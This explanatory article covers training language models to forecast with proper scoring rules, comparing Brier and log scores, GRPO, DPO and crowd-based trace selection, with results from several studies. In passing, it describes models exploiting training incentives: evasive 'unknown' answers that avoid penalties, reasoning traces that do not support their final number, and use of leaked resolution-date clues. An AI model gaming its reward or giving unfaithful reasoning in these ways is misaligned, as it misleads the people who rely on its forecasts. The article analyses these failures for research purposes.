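# Reasoning styles of language models trained to forecast with proper scoring rules

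## Scoring rules, training methods and reasoning styles

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim about the future, such as a 0.7 chance that a bill passes by June. Weather services have issued these forecasts for decades, and thousands of volunteers have made them in geopolitical forecasting tournaments since the 2010s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make them too. Given a question and some news articles, a model writes out its considerations in prose (its reasoning trace) and ends with a probability. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to do this by having them forecast events whose outcomes are already known and rewarding the forecasts that did well.

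The reward is usually a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best score, on average, for reporting the true probability. This guarantee applies only to the reported probability, not to the reasoning written before it. Whether training produces a model that weighs evidence carefully, argues too confidently or hedges out of habit is therefore an open empirical question. Answering it requires some vocabulary from statistics, machine learning and the psychology of judgment.

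### What a scoring rule rewards

For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, so trainers use its negative as a reward. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, with a maximum of zero and no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then occurs scores minus infinity. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, preferred the Brier score for ranking human forecasters partly because people do enter 0 and 1, and the log score then needs some arbitrary adjustment.

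*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition of propriety. If a forecaster's best judgment is Q and they report P, S(P, Q) is the score they should expect. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as good as S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if only P = Q achieves the best expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

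An event with a true chance of 0.7 shows how the Brier and log scores differ. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports p has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The 0.21 is unavoidable, and (p − 0.7)² is the penalty for reporting a probability other than 0.7. The table gives the expected loss for several reports, with the sign of the log score flipped so that lower is better in both columns.

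| Reported probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

If an event's true probability is 0.7, the Brier score gives forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 the same expected penalty, since both miss by 0.2. The log score penalizes 0.9 more, and its expected penalty rises quickly as the forecast approaches 1. Moving from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05 to the expected Brier penalty but makes the expected log penalty infinite. Other strictly proper rules, such as the spherical score and the beta family, give more weight to errors in different parts of the probability scale.

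A scoring rule that seems reasonable can still reward overconfidence. If the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, then forecasting probability p for an event with a 70% chance earns an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery also point out that converting a proper score into a skill score, which expresses a forecaster's average score relative to that of a reference forecast, generally makes it improper.

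A proper scoring rule also favors honest forecasts only on average. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and does happen, a forecast of 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.01, while the honest forecast of 0.7 gets 0.09 (lower is better). If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49. The exaggerated forecast therefore scores better 70% of the time but much worse the other 30%. Each real event has only one outcome, so training scores forecasts on single results, and honest forecasts score better overall only across many questions.

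### Calibration, resolution and the base-rate forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a page of statistical notes, gives the example of snow falling on 90% of the days for which the forecast gave a 90% chance of snow. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasts are grouped by stated probability, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's mean forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by group size.

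A forecaster can easily be perfectly calibrated and still be close to useless. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve yes, a program that prints 0.3 every time has an ECE of zero, but it gives the same answer for likely and unlikely events. It lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which might use the long-run record of 4 July temperatures in Seattle as the forecast for next 4 July. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to be of much help.

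The Brier score takes in both properties, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart again:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency of the events that received it. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between those observed frequencies and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and depends only on the questions. The split into these three terms is exact when forecasts take a limited set of values and approximate when an analyst has to pool nearby values. According to *Probabilistic Metrics and Proper Scoring Rules*, an online textbook chapter, every proper score has a split of this kind.

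In a hypothetical example, four forecasters answer the same 100 questions. Fifty are long shots, of which 5 resolve yes, and the other 50 are toss-ups, of which 25 resolve yes, for a total of 30.

| Forecaster | Long shots | Toss-ups | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorts well, calibrated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
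| Sorts well, overconfident | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Sorts well, hedges | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The hedger still gives long shots and toss-ups different probabilities, so it still separates them. The overconfident forecaster can also tell them apart, yet it scores worse than the program that cannot. Relabelling every 0.8 as 0.5 and every 0 as 0.1 would turn the third forecaster into the second without any new knowledge of the world. A model's Brier score can therefore improve a good deal during training because its probabilities became less extreme, even if it understands events no better than before. Improving resolution is harder because the model has to sort the questions better.

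The uncertainty term is also a reason not to compare scores across question sets. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes. Forecasting that base rate, 0.285, for every question would score about 0.204. On a set where half the events happen, forecasting the base rate would score 0.25.

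### How a language model learns from outcomes

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Everything developers do afterwards to make it useful is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts post-training into three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to write text like a set of finished examples. For forecasting, the examples might be a few thousand good analyses, each ending in a probability. The model learns the style of these analyses, but the training doesn't check the model's own forecasts against outcomes.

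Preference training uses pairs of answers, one ranked better than the other. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which then grades new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. What the model learns depends on how the answers are ranked. People may rank them by taste, but on forecasting questions a trainer can also rank them by which forecast probability was closer to the outcome.

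Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that checks the model's answer. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution. In forecasting, it applies a scoring rule to the stated probability and the recorded outcome. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says the three methods teach form, taste and judgment, respectively. "Judgment" slightly overstates what the method teaches in forecasting, because the program scores only the final probability.

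The events have to be over before training starts, so researchers reconstruct what was known beforehand. Turtel and colleagues asked whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, and gave the model only articles published by 15 January. The answer came from later articles. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes two ways this can go wrong. The model can appear to predict an outcome it has already read about, either because an article from after the cut-off slipped into the material or because its original training text contained the outcome.

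Most of the forecasting experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO. For forecasting, the algorithm works as follows.

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, so that the traces and the final probabilities differ. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question; Turtel and colleagues used 8.
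2. A program reads off each final probability and scores it against the outcome.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The training step makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely in future, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and in the original version a penalty also discourages drift away from the starting model.

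Suppose four answers assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event whose true probability is 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average, at 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 |
| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

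On any one question, GRPO most strongly reinforces the most extreme forecast toward the actual outcome. The true probability does best only in the last column, whose entries are several times smaller than the swings that produce them. When GRPO is trained on forecasts, the correct signal is therefore weak and the noise is strong. Ordinary GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which upsets this balance. Dr. GRPO, the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), omits this step.

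The training procedure affects reasoning style partly because all the tokens of an answer share one advantage. If traces that mention historical frequencies tend to end in better forecasts, such mentions will become more common. A phrase that merely accompanies better forecasts, without improving them, will also become more common because it receives the same advantage.

The algorithm can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. If all eight answers give the same probability, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeekMath reports that training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. It suggests that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This result comes from a small model on school and competition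 mathematics and may not apply to forecasting. If it does, a model trained to forecast will mostly settle on one of the ways of reasoning it already had.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and what people write

The best-known account of reasoning styles in forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers forecasts he collected from the 1980s onwards from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock called them hedgehogs or foxes, labels he borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply a single theory to every case and are confident in the result. Foxes draw on many sources, distrust grand schemes and correct themselves as they go. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

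Tetlock classified his experts as foxes or hedgehogs mainly by questionnaire, but classifying a language model's reasoning trace means looking for signs of each style in the text. A fox-like forecaster starts from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), weighs several considerations for and against, and revises the estimate, while a hedgehog-like forecaster argues from one big idea. Researchers can first check in people whether these signs are associated with accuracy, because forecasting tournaments have tens of thousands of written rationales paired with forecasts whose outcomes are known.

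Zong and colleagues studied forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They started with 426,909 predictions on 441 yes-or-no questions and kept those with a usable English justification from people who had written at least five. This left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people. They then compared the 500 most accurate people with the 500 least accurate, after adjusting Brier scores for question difficulty. The accurate group wrote more (69 tokens on average against 47), made more uncertain statements, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language, and used more words about the past and fewer about the present and future. "It seems unlikely" and "however" at the start of a sentence were among the strongest markers of a good forecaster, while phrases like "there will be" and "will continue to" marked a poor one. Their classifiers told the two groups apart from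 text alone about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing only the most and least accurate people raises this figure, which fell to around 65% with 1,000 people in each group, close to the whole sample.

In June 2026, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock, published *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a study of about the same size with a far more detailed analysis of the texts. They took 55,463 rationales from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o graded each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, and for most of these the researchers had predicted in advance whether the pattern would go with better or worse accuracy. A regression then combined the grades into one quality score. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts, measured against the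 crowd's forecast at the time, and 0.51 for people, averaged over a season. Most of the difference comes from luck, which strongly affects single forecasts but averages out over many. The same formula, without refitting, gave correlations of 0.16 and 0.46 on 42,809 rationales about events of summer 2025. These events took place well after GPT-4o's training data ends, so the correlations do not simply reflect outcomes it had seen in training.

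The results only partly match Tetlock's description of the fox. As he would expect, confirmation bias, oversimplification and reliance on gut feeling went with worse forecasts, and so did the inside view, which means studying the case at hand without asking what happened in similar ones. No analytical pattern went with lower accuracy. But when all the patterns were included in the same regression, explicit use of statistics and base rates added almost nothing, and weighing conflicting considerations ("on the other hand") dropped out. These patterns may still be useful, since this type of regression discards patterns that overlap with others. Agreement between the rationale and the numerical forecast had the largest positive weight, both for single forecasts and for people. For single forecasts, the largest negative weight went to extreme confidence, which means writing that an event "will"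 or "will not" happen.

Counting hedge words in a trace is a poor way to judge whether its author is well calibrated, and the two studies reached different results on tentative language. Zong and colleagues found more of it among good forecasters, whereas Karvetski and colleagues found that speculation with "could" and "might" went with slightly worse forecasts. Both can be true, because "it seems unlikely" commits the writer to a side and a rough strength, while "they might retaliate" commits the writer to neither. Claims that an outcome was inevitable or impossible even went with somewhat better forecasts once the regression had accounted for extreme confidence, presumably because some tournament questions were close to settled.

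Readers' judgments of reasoning are also an unreliable guide to forecast accuracy. Fellow forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the rationales without seeing the numerical forecasts. Their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the quality score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), though length had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts, and readers barely marked down extreme confidence. In the 2025 data, readers' ratings correlated with single-forecast accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the quality score's 0.16, so the weakness may lie partly in the first set of instructions. Readers still favored longer rationales in that data. Preference training on such ratings would probably lengthen reasoning traces before it improved forecasts.

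These findings are all correlational. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that people leave out what they cannot put into words and add justifications after the fact, and their quality score is better at picking out the worst rationales than at ranking the good ones. A randomised training course in probability, run inside the tournament, made people's rationales more statistical and more factual, but it is unclear whether the change in writing is what makes forecasts better. The same uncertainty applies to language models, because a trainer can change the style of a trace with a sentence of instructions.

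### Four kinds of doubt that look alike

A model that answers 0.5, or something near it, may be doing quite different things.

A forecast near 50% may be warranted, as in a close election with poor polling, even though it will look too cautious once the result is known. Over many such forecasts, about half the events should happen. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because a program that only reports base rates also passes it. A better test is whether anyone with the same information could have separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

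Reflexive hedging moves the probability towards an even split regardless of the evidence. If the evidence supports 0.9 and the model reports 0.6, its expected Brier score is 0.09 worse. Events forecast at 0.6 then happen far more than 60% of the time, and those forecast at 0.4 far less than 40%. Hedging, like overconfidence, worsens the reliability term in the decomposition of the Brier score, but its errors run in the opposite direction.

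Evasion means giving no real answer, or an answer with almost no confidence behind it, to avoid a penalty. A yes-or-no question leaves little room for it, since a probability near 0 is itself a strong claim. There is more room when the model has to name an answer, such as the winner of a prize, and state its confidence in that answer. If the Brier score is applied to the confidence alone, a throwaway name with a confidence of 0.01 receives almost no penalty. If wrong answers are penalized and "unknown" is not, answering "unknown" can be the best strategy. Evasion shows up in the share of questions that get a real answer, but calibration figures can miss it completely. Despairing prose is weaker evidence, because forecasters can complain about uncertainty and still enter a number, as those studied by Karvetski and colleagues did. That study used the label "wallowing in uncertainty" for forecasters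 who lament that a situation is too complex to call. The researchers expected this pattern to go with poor accuracy, but across people it went with slightly better accuracy (a correlation of 0.12).

Incoherent hedging is visible only when related forecasts are compared. Suppose one of three candidates must win an election, and a model asked about each separately gives each a 0.4 chance. Each forecast looks modest, but they sum to 1.2. Whoever wins, the three Brier scores total 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a forecaster who gave each candidate one third. The difference is small but certain, and the error can be detected without knowing the outcome. A model makes the same type of mistake if it gives an event a 0.35 chance of happening by March and a 0.30 chance of happening by June.

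### What honesty about uncertainty could mean

Researchers often describe a proper scoring rule as an incentive for honesty, but "honesty" can mean at least three things here. In the weakest sense, an honest forecaster is a calibrated one, so events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time over the long run. A program that always forecasts the base rate is honest in this sense, even though it has no information about the particular case.

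In the second sense, which is closer to everyday use, a forecaster is honest if the reported number matches the forecaster's own belief. Gneiting and Raftery use this sense when they write of encouraging a forecaster to quote her "true belief". An honest forecaster can still be badly calibrated if it is overconfident, and a forecaster with inside knowledge can be calibrated but dishonest if it reports only the base rate. For a language model, it is also hard to say what the belief is. It might be the probability the model gives when someone rephrases the question, the spread of its answers over repeated attempts, or a quantity that researchers measure in its internal activity, and these may not agree. Training on a proper score rewards the best number the model can produce from its information, so it should bring report and belief closer together, though it may do so by changing the belief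 as much as the report.

Honesty can also mean that the reasoning supports the number. In the version Karvetski and colleagues describe for people, forecasters give the highest probability to the outcome their text presents as most likely, and the doubt they express fits the size of the number. For language models, even this standard may be too weak. As Xu and colleagues note, a coherent trace need not be faithful, since a model can reach conclusions that its preceding steps do not support, and until the event is resolved there is no outcome to reveal the mismatch. For example, a trace might present both sides evenly, give no reason to prefer either, and end at 0.93. The number may be calibrated, and it may be the model's best estimate by any other test. GRPO with a scoring rule as its only reward will reinforce that trace exactly as strongly as one whose arguments support 0.93.

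## Fine-tuning on selected reasoning, 2024 and early 2025

Before reinforcement learning became the usual way to train forecasters, researchers had models write many reasoning traces, used the outcomes to pick the good ones, and trained on those. The two best-known studies judged traces by how close their forecasts came to the outcome. Neither selection rule rewards honest probabilities the way a proper score does, and the studies handled this problem very differently.

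### Traces that beat the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and held back 914 for testing, all published after the models' training data ends. Without news or extra training, the best of 14 models, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the crowd (each platform's combined user forecast).

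Their system searched for news, summarised it and passed the summaries to a model along with a scratchpad, a prompt that sets out the reasoning step by step. The steps in the best scratchpad were to rephrase the question, argue for both answers, weigh the arguments, give a first estimate, and then check that estimate for over- or underconfidence and consider historical base rates. These steps are close to fox-like reasoning, and they came from the prompt rather than from training.

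To make training data, the researchers ran the system on each training question at up to five dates. At each date they retrieved two sets of articles and gave each set to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with four different scratchpads, which produced 16 traces. They kept a trace only if its forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's. They also dropped traces whose forecasts were more than 0.15 from the crowd's, because selecting on score alone could teach overconfidence. In the remaining traces, they replaced the final forecast with the average of the model's number and the crowd's. Of 73,632 traces, 13,253 passed. The researchers fine-tuned an older GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent of these, without the scratchpad instructions in the input, so that it would learn to reason this way unprompted.

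The crowd test can make a model overconfident even when the crowd is exactly right. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the crowd also forecasts 0.7.

| Forecast in the trace | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating the crowd | Chance of passing with the 0.15 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 70% | 70% |
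| 0.95 | 0.27 | 70% | 0 |

If the crowd's forecast of 0.7 is correct, a trace that also forecasts 0.7 ties with the crowd and never passes. A higher forecast beats the crowd if the event happens, and a lower one beats it if the event does not. Without the limit, a trace at 0.95 passes as often as one at 0.8, despite its much worse expected score. The limit removes the trace at 0.95 but leaves a small bias. If traces at 0.6 and 0.8 are equally common, those that pass have an average forecast of 0.74, and averaging with the crowd lowers this to 0.72.

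Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe the rule as a band that extends from the crowd's forecast towards the outcome. If the crowd's forecast is 0.6 and the event happens, anything from 0.6 to 0.75 counts as correct. The model therefore learns mainly to agree with the crowd, and to lean slightly towards what happened. The averaging step also makes the final forecast match the reasoning less closely, because a trace whose reasoning supports 0.75 now ends with 0.675. The gap is at most 0.075, but agreement between text and number was the strongest sign of accuracy in Karvetski and colleagues' study of human rationales.

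### What the crowd test achieved

The full system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from a newer version of GPT-4 that had no forecasting training. Its combined forecasts were nearly as accurate as the crowd's.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
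| System without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |

News improved the score by 0.020 and fine-tuning by a further 0.007. Selection may not account for all of the 0.007, because the fine-tuned model also imitated the writing of two newer models and its targets contained the crowd's forecasts. Training a model on randomly chosen traces would have separated these effects, but none of the study's three ablations (tests that change or remove part of the system) did this.

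Halawi and colleagues found that the system's calibration was close to the crowd's and that most of its remaining error was underconfidence. When the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, the system scored better than the crowd on the validation questions (0.199 against 0.246), but barely better on the test questions (0.238 against 0.240). It did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities.

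The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge. Combining six forecasts may also have pulled extreme forecasts towards the middle, and the crowd test works badly near 0 and 1. If the crowd's forecast is 0.03 and the event does not happen, only forecasts below 0.03 pass, and a hedging model seldom gives those. If the event does happen, any forecast between 0.03 and 0.18 passes. The training data could therefore contain too many surprises and too few cases where near-certainty was justified. The ablations did not remove the 0.15 limit, so it is unclear how much overconfidence the limit prevented.

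A single outcome carries little information about a probability, which is the case for relying on the crowd. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the true answer as the percentage chance of an event and replaced it with a randomly drawn outcome, either 0 or 100. After 512 problems, the first copy got about 75% right and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for correct formatting, got about 67.5%, so at this small scale the random outcomes were no better than no feedback on the answers. Levy used reinforcement learning, not trace selection. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation and said it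 weakened the thesis's outcome-based results.

Lee and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts are better training targets than outcomes for rare kinds of events, while outcomes are better when there are many similar events and luck averages out. They add that training only on crowd forecasts would make it hard for a model to surpass the crowd.

### Ranking pairs by the outcome

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, did not use crowd forecasts. They took 12,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The 9,800 training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and the 2,300 test questions between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025. They trained two fairly small models, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

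The researchers had each model answer each training question once, then up to four more times until it gave a different forecast. They dropped questions on which the forecast never changed, which left 9,427 pairs of reasoning traces. In each pair, the trace whose forecast was closer to the outcome became the preferred answer for direct preference optimisation (DPO). They called this self-play because the same model produced both traces.

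The controls were copies of both models trained with randomised rankings. Their training data contained the same kind of news and reasoning, so an advantage over them should come from the outcomes.

| Model | Brier score before training | Randomised ranking | Ranking by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Ranking by outcome improved the Brier score by about 10% for Phi-4 and 7% for DeepSeek. Compared with the controls, the gain was about 7% for both. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196, which was not significantly better than either. Phi-4 used a scratchpad much like Halawi and colleagues', while DeepSeek's prompt mostly told it to act as an expert superforecaster. Both improved, which suggests the gain does not depend on spelling out fox-like steps in the prompt, but each prompt was tested on only one model, so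 the evidence is weak.

The choice of news dates may have inflated the gain. The researchers collected news from 14 days before each question resolved, and Halawi and colleagues had warned that tying the news date to the resolution date leaks information. A question about whether something will happen by 31 December usually resolves early only if it happens. If the news stops in early October, the long gap before the closing date is a clue that the answer is yes. Training on real outcomes can teach a model to use this clue. The control would not expose the problem, because its random rankings cannot teach the model to do so. The size of the effect depends on how many questions resolved early, which the paper does not report.

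### Why the closer forecast can be the worse one

Ranking by closeness to the outcome is not a proper score. Suppose an event again has a true chance of 0.7, and one trace in a pair ends at 0.7 and the other at 0.95.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 0.7 trace | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the 0.95 trace | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
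| Preferred trace | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 in 70% of cases |

The trace at 0.95 usually wins by about 0.09, but when it loses, it loses by about 0.41. DPO uses only which trace won, not by how much. Squaring the two errors does not change which is smaller, so it does not affect which trace wins. Turtel and colleagues wrote that the squared error in the Brier score "naturally mitigates overconfidence", which would be true if training used the size of the error. For any event that is more likely than not, the higher of two forecasts wins more often, so a forecast of 1 wins most often.

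DPO can also turn a modest preference into a strong one. In theory, with unlimited data, if one trace wins 70% of comparisons with another, training multiplies the odds of the model writing it instead of the other by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With the study's β of 0.1, the factor is nearly 5,000. Real training, with one outcome per question, will not settle at exactly this value, but it pushes the odds in the same direction.

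Forecasting competitions among people create the same incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who put an event's chance at 0.8 and 0.9 and compete for one prize. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Because only winning counts, this incentive remains even when a proper score decides the winner, so replacing the distance measure with a proper score would not have fixed the ranking. The statistician who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

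Turtel and colleagues saw more extreme results after training, though they did not call this overconfidence. They counted very accurate forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05 (within about 0.22 of the outcome), and very inaccurate ones, with a score above 0.5 (off by more than about 0.71).

| Model | Very accurate, before and after | Very inaccurate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.0% to 35.7% | 7.3% to 8.9% |
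| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 23.2% to 32.8% | 7.5% to 8.5% |

Both groups grew, as expected if forecasts moved towards 0 and 1. The researchers concluded that the extra hits more than made up for the extra large errors, and the average scores support this. The models may have started out too cautious, so that more extreme forecasts improved their scores. But the study did not measure calibration, so it cannot show whether the forecasts became too extreme. It also cannot show whether the models got better at separating likely from unlikely events or only made more extreme forecasts. The control does not settle this, because its random rankings favoured neither change.

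Some of the same researchers soon turned to reinforcement learning with the Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that DPO was clearly less well calibrated than their best new method.

### What replaced selection

Reinforcement learning with a proper score uses the size of each win and loss, which ranking discards. The model also learns from forecasts it makes during training rather than from traces collected beforehand. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) present their method partly as a departure from Halawi and colleagues' approach for this reason. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 questions. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its expected calibration error fell from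 0.22 to 0.10.

Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on single outcomes may still encourage rationales that explain what happened instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. Fine-tuning on selected traces carries the same risk, because a trace whose forecast favors the correct outcome by luck enters the training data with all its arguments.

General progress in language models also led to better scores than those from 2024. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on Metaculus questions with news summaries but no forecasting-specific training. That is better than the crowd's 0.149 in Halawi and colleagues' study, although the questions were different. A group of expert forecasters still beat o3.

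Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) still used selection as a baseline in *Alignment Forecasting*, which asked models to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make another model misbehave. They trained a model on its own traces, keeping only those with a Brier score below 0.25. Any forecast on the correct side of 0.5 passes this test. A forecast of 0.55 passes whenever one of 0.95 would, so the rule teaches a model which side of 0.5 to choose but not how confident to be. The rule also favors low forecasts when most answers are no, as in their test set, where the misbehavior appeared in only about 22% of cases. A model trained this way can improve its score by learning that the answer is usually no.

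## Forecasts that run to 0 and 1: training on Polymarket questions

In May 2025, Turtel and colleagues reported that ordinary GRPO with a Brier reward pushed many forecasts to exactly 0 or 1, even though the reward penalises confident mistakes more than cautious ones. The cause was GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation, not the scoring rule.

### The training runs

The researchers used the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger had trained with DPO. They started with about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 generated by their own software, on subjects from macroeconomics to weather. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and scheduled close, and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. Picking the date at random mostly avoids the clue that resolution dates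 could give in the DPO study.

The reward was the negative Brier score. If the program could not find a probability in the output, the model received −1, the worst possible reward. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because with repeated passes it learned the outcomes and overfit severely. The test set was 3,300 later Polymarket questions, on which an unreadable answer received a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

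Turtel and colleagues compared DPO with three reinforcement-learning methods:

- Ordinary GRPO sampled four answers per question and divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- Modified GRPO left out the division and kept every other setting the same.
- ReMax subtracted a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group average, and did not divide. It also used twice the learning rate, so any lead it has over the other two may not come from the different baseline.

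Three of the five authors, including Turtel and Franklin, work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting tools and lists Turtel as its founder and chief executive. According to the company's *Overview*, customers can send any yes-or-no question to its hosted model and get back a probability. The company therefore benefits commercially from good results. Its question-generating system is proprietary, so other groups would struggle to repeat the larger runs. However, two other groups have reproduced the finding about normalisation, so that finding does not depend on the company's word.

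### Certainty and gibberish

The three runs differed greatly in how often they gave extreme forecasts.

| Training run | Forecasts below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no guardrails | 39.3% |
| Modified GRPO, no guardrails | 7.9% |
| With guardrails, on the larger question set | 13.1% |

Many of the extreme forecasts under ordinary GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron. The model called the probability "almost zero" and entered 0. On another question, it included a caveat but still gave a probability of 1: "Therefore, unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

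The Brier score barely penalizes moving a forecast from near-certainty to certainty. If an event has a true probability of 0.97, forecasting 1 instead of 0.97 adds 0.0009 to the expected penalty.

A high share of extreme forecasts does not prove overconfidence, though. Some Polymarket questions are nearly settled when the forecaster sees them, and a well-informed forecaster would often go below 10% or above 90%. The Brier scores also differed much less than the shares in the table. After training on the first 10,000 questions, ordinary GRPO scored 0.210 and modified GRPO 0.206, compared with 0.214 for the untrained model. Modified GRPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.097, not far below the untrained model's 0.118. The ECE does not show the direction of the errors, so the modified run, with 7.9% of its forecasts at the extremes, may have been hedging too much.

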